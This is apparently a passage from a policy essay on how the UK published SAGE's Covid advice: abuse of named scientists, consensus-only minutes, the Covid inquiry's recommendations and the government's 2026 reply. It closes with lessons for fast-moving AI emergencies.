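Many scientists suffered personally for advising the government. In June 2021 two men harassed and assaulted Whitty in a London park, and he needed close police protection for nine months. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of his deputies, said people had threatened to cut his family's throats and that police had asked the family to move out for a few days. Julia Gog, a Cambridge mathematician who took part in SAGE, received abuse from people who "clearly regarded scientists as 'fair game'". Press photographers waited outside some advisers' homes.

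Publishing SAGE's membership did not cause all of the abuse. Whitty and Van-Tam regularly appeared at televised press conferences, so the public would have known who they were even if the list had stayed secret. The list made more difference to academics who rarely appeared on television. Stuart Wainwright, who ran the office that supports SAGE, told the Covid inquiry that publishing the group's papers had led to more abuse, according to openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*.

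Wainwright still thought it right to publish them, but he objected to the government publishing only SAGE's advice. Readers could see scientists proposing to close pubs, but not the economic advice against it or who had given that advice, so they could easily conclude that the scientists were in charge. The inquiry's summary, in another post by East Devon Watch, suggests that this impression and the talk of "following the science" may have contributed to the abuse. If so, publishing the other advice as well might have protected the scientists better than publishing less.

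SAGE's modellers had a similar problem with their scenarios. A reasonable worst-case scenario describes what could happen if nobody acts. The government publicly used some of these scenarios to justify the second lockdown, and newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers when the "predictions" did not come true. Explaining beforehand that scenarios are not forecasts might have spared the modellers some of this criticism, but they had already written several guides for ministers, who still confused the two.

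Whitty thought that governments should publish scientific advice by default, but he was more doubtful about naming the scientists who gave it. He argued that the risks may outweigh the benefits of openness if scientists or their families become targets, or if the best experts refuse to serve. Devi Sridhar, who sat on the Scottish advisory group and received death threats, said she didn't know whether she would do it again. The risk to recruitment seems real, though nobody appears to have counted how many scientists have since turned down a place on SAGE.

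### Minutes that left out disagreement

SAGE's minutes gave a consensus view, usually without minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, complained of "too much emphasis on consensus and too little on minority views", which he thought left ministers with too few options. The government had adopted this format after a 2010 review of the response to swine flu, which recommended a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice", so publication didn't create it. Publication can still make minutes blander, as it seems to have done at the Federal Reserve.

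There seems to be no study of whether SAGE's minutes became more cautious after May 2020. The September minutes were fairly blunt about the danger of waiting. They name 34 of the 51 people at the meeting, omitting only officials, but don't show whether any of the scientists opposed a circuit breaker.

Whitty admitted that the format had this weakness, but said ministers could learn about disagreements in other ways. He and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson, and officials could listen to SAGE's debates. The public had neither source, so the consensus format hid more from readers of the published minutes than from the government. A researcher told Davis (2021) that advice Whitty and Vallance gave outside SAGE also stayed private.

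Van-Tam defended the consensus format by arguing that if the Prime Minister heard several conflicting opinions, he would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person's view. This is a good reason to give ministers a main conclusion, but it doesn't rule out adding a sentence on who might be wrong and why. Hallett judged that the consensus approach had worked on balance, because recording every opinion would have taken too long. But she wanted future minutes to state how confident the group was and to explain any important uncertainties.

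### The inquiry's recommendations and the government's reply

Hallett recommended that in a major emergency all four UK governments should publish technical advice on scientific, economic and social matters, and the minutes of expert groups, "at the earliest opportunity". They could withhold material for good reasons, such as national security, personal safety, commercial confidentiality or legal privilege. Her examples do not include advice on a policy that ministers are still considering, an exception the government had used for SAGE, but a minister could still argue for that exception because her list is not exhaustive.

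She also recommended standard terms for advisers, including pay for substantial work, support services and help with personal and online security. These would reduce the burden of publication on named advisers. She did not recommend hiding their names, although her exception for personal safety might allow it.

In its reply on 25 March, the UK Government (2026) said it would try to publish SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable, but repeated its 2024 guidance that it would do so "as and when appropriate". It made no specific commitment to publish economic advice, the main thing missing in 2020. Much of its answer on publication described websites and scripts that may help the public prepare for emergencies but don't show what advisers have told ministers.

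The government also said that ministers of the day would have to weigh the risks of publishing against factors including "the maturity of the technical advice and public opinion". Immature advice can mislead people, but almost all advice is immature at the start of an emergency, so ministers could almost always give this reason for withholding it then. Public opinion is a worse reason, since it would let them withhold advice because it was likely to be unpopular or was more popular than their policy.

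The reply was more definite about support for advisers. The government promised to review their terms by 2027 and to write guidance on when to compensate universities and companies whose staff spend a long time away from their usual work.

### Advice that goes out of date in weeks

The office that supports SAGE also advises ministers on other subjects, and Wainwright gave artificial intelligence as an example in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023). Like SAGE in September 2020, advisers in an AI emergency might have to recommend drastic measures within days, before they had good evidence about what would work.

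Their evidence would also go out of date quickly. On 17 September SAGE warned that its estimates did not fully reflect the previous two to three weeks and that testing problems made them less certain than usual (*SAGE 57 minutes*). By the time the government published those minutes on 30 October, they were no longer a guide to current infections, and Johnson announced the lockdown the next day. A 43-day delay would also take up much of an AI evaluation's useful life, since a developer may replace a model in about three months, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2.

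Pandemic advisers find out fairly soon whether they were right. Hospitals count admissions every day, so a modeller who forecasts too many will know within weeks. Advisers who warn about AI often have no similar way to check their warnings.

Explaining the reasons for AI safety advice in public can also help attackers, a risk SAGE didn't face with its case for a lockdown. The British government's reply to Hallett allows for withholding advice when "novel aspects of the emergency" mean that sharing it could cause harm. Ministers could easily use that exception for AI, sometimes with good reason.
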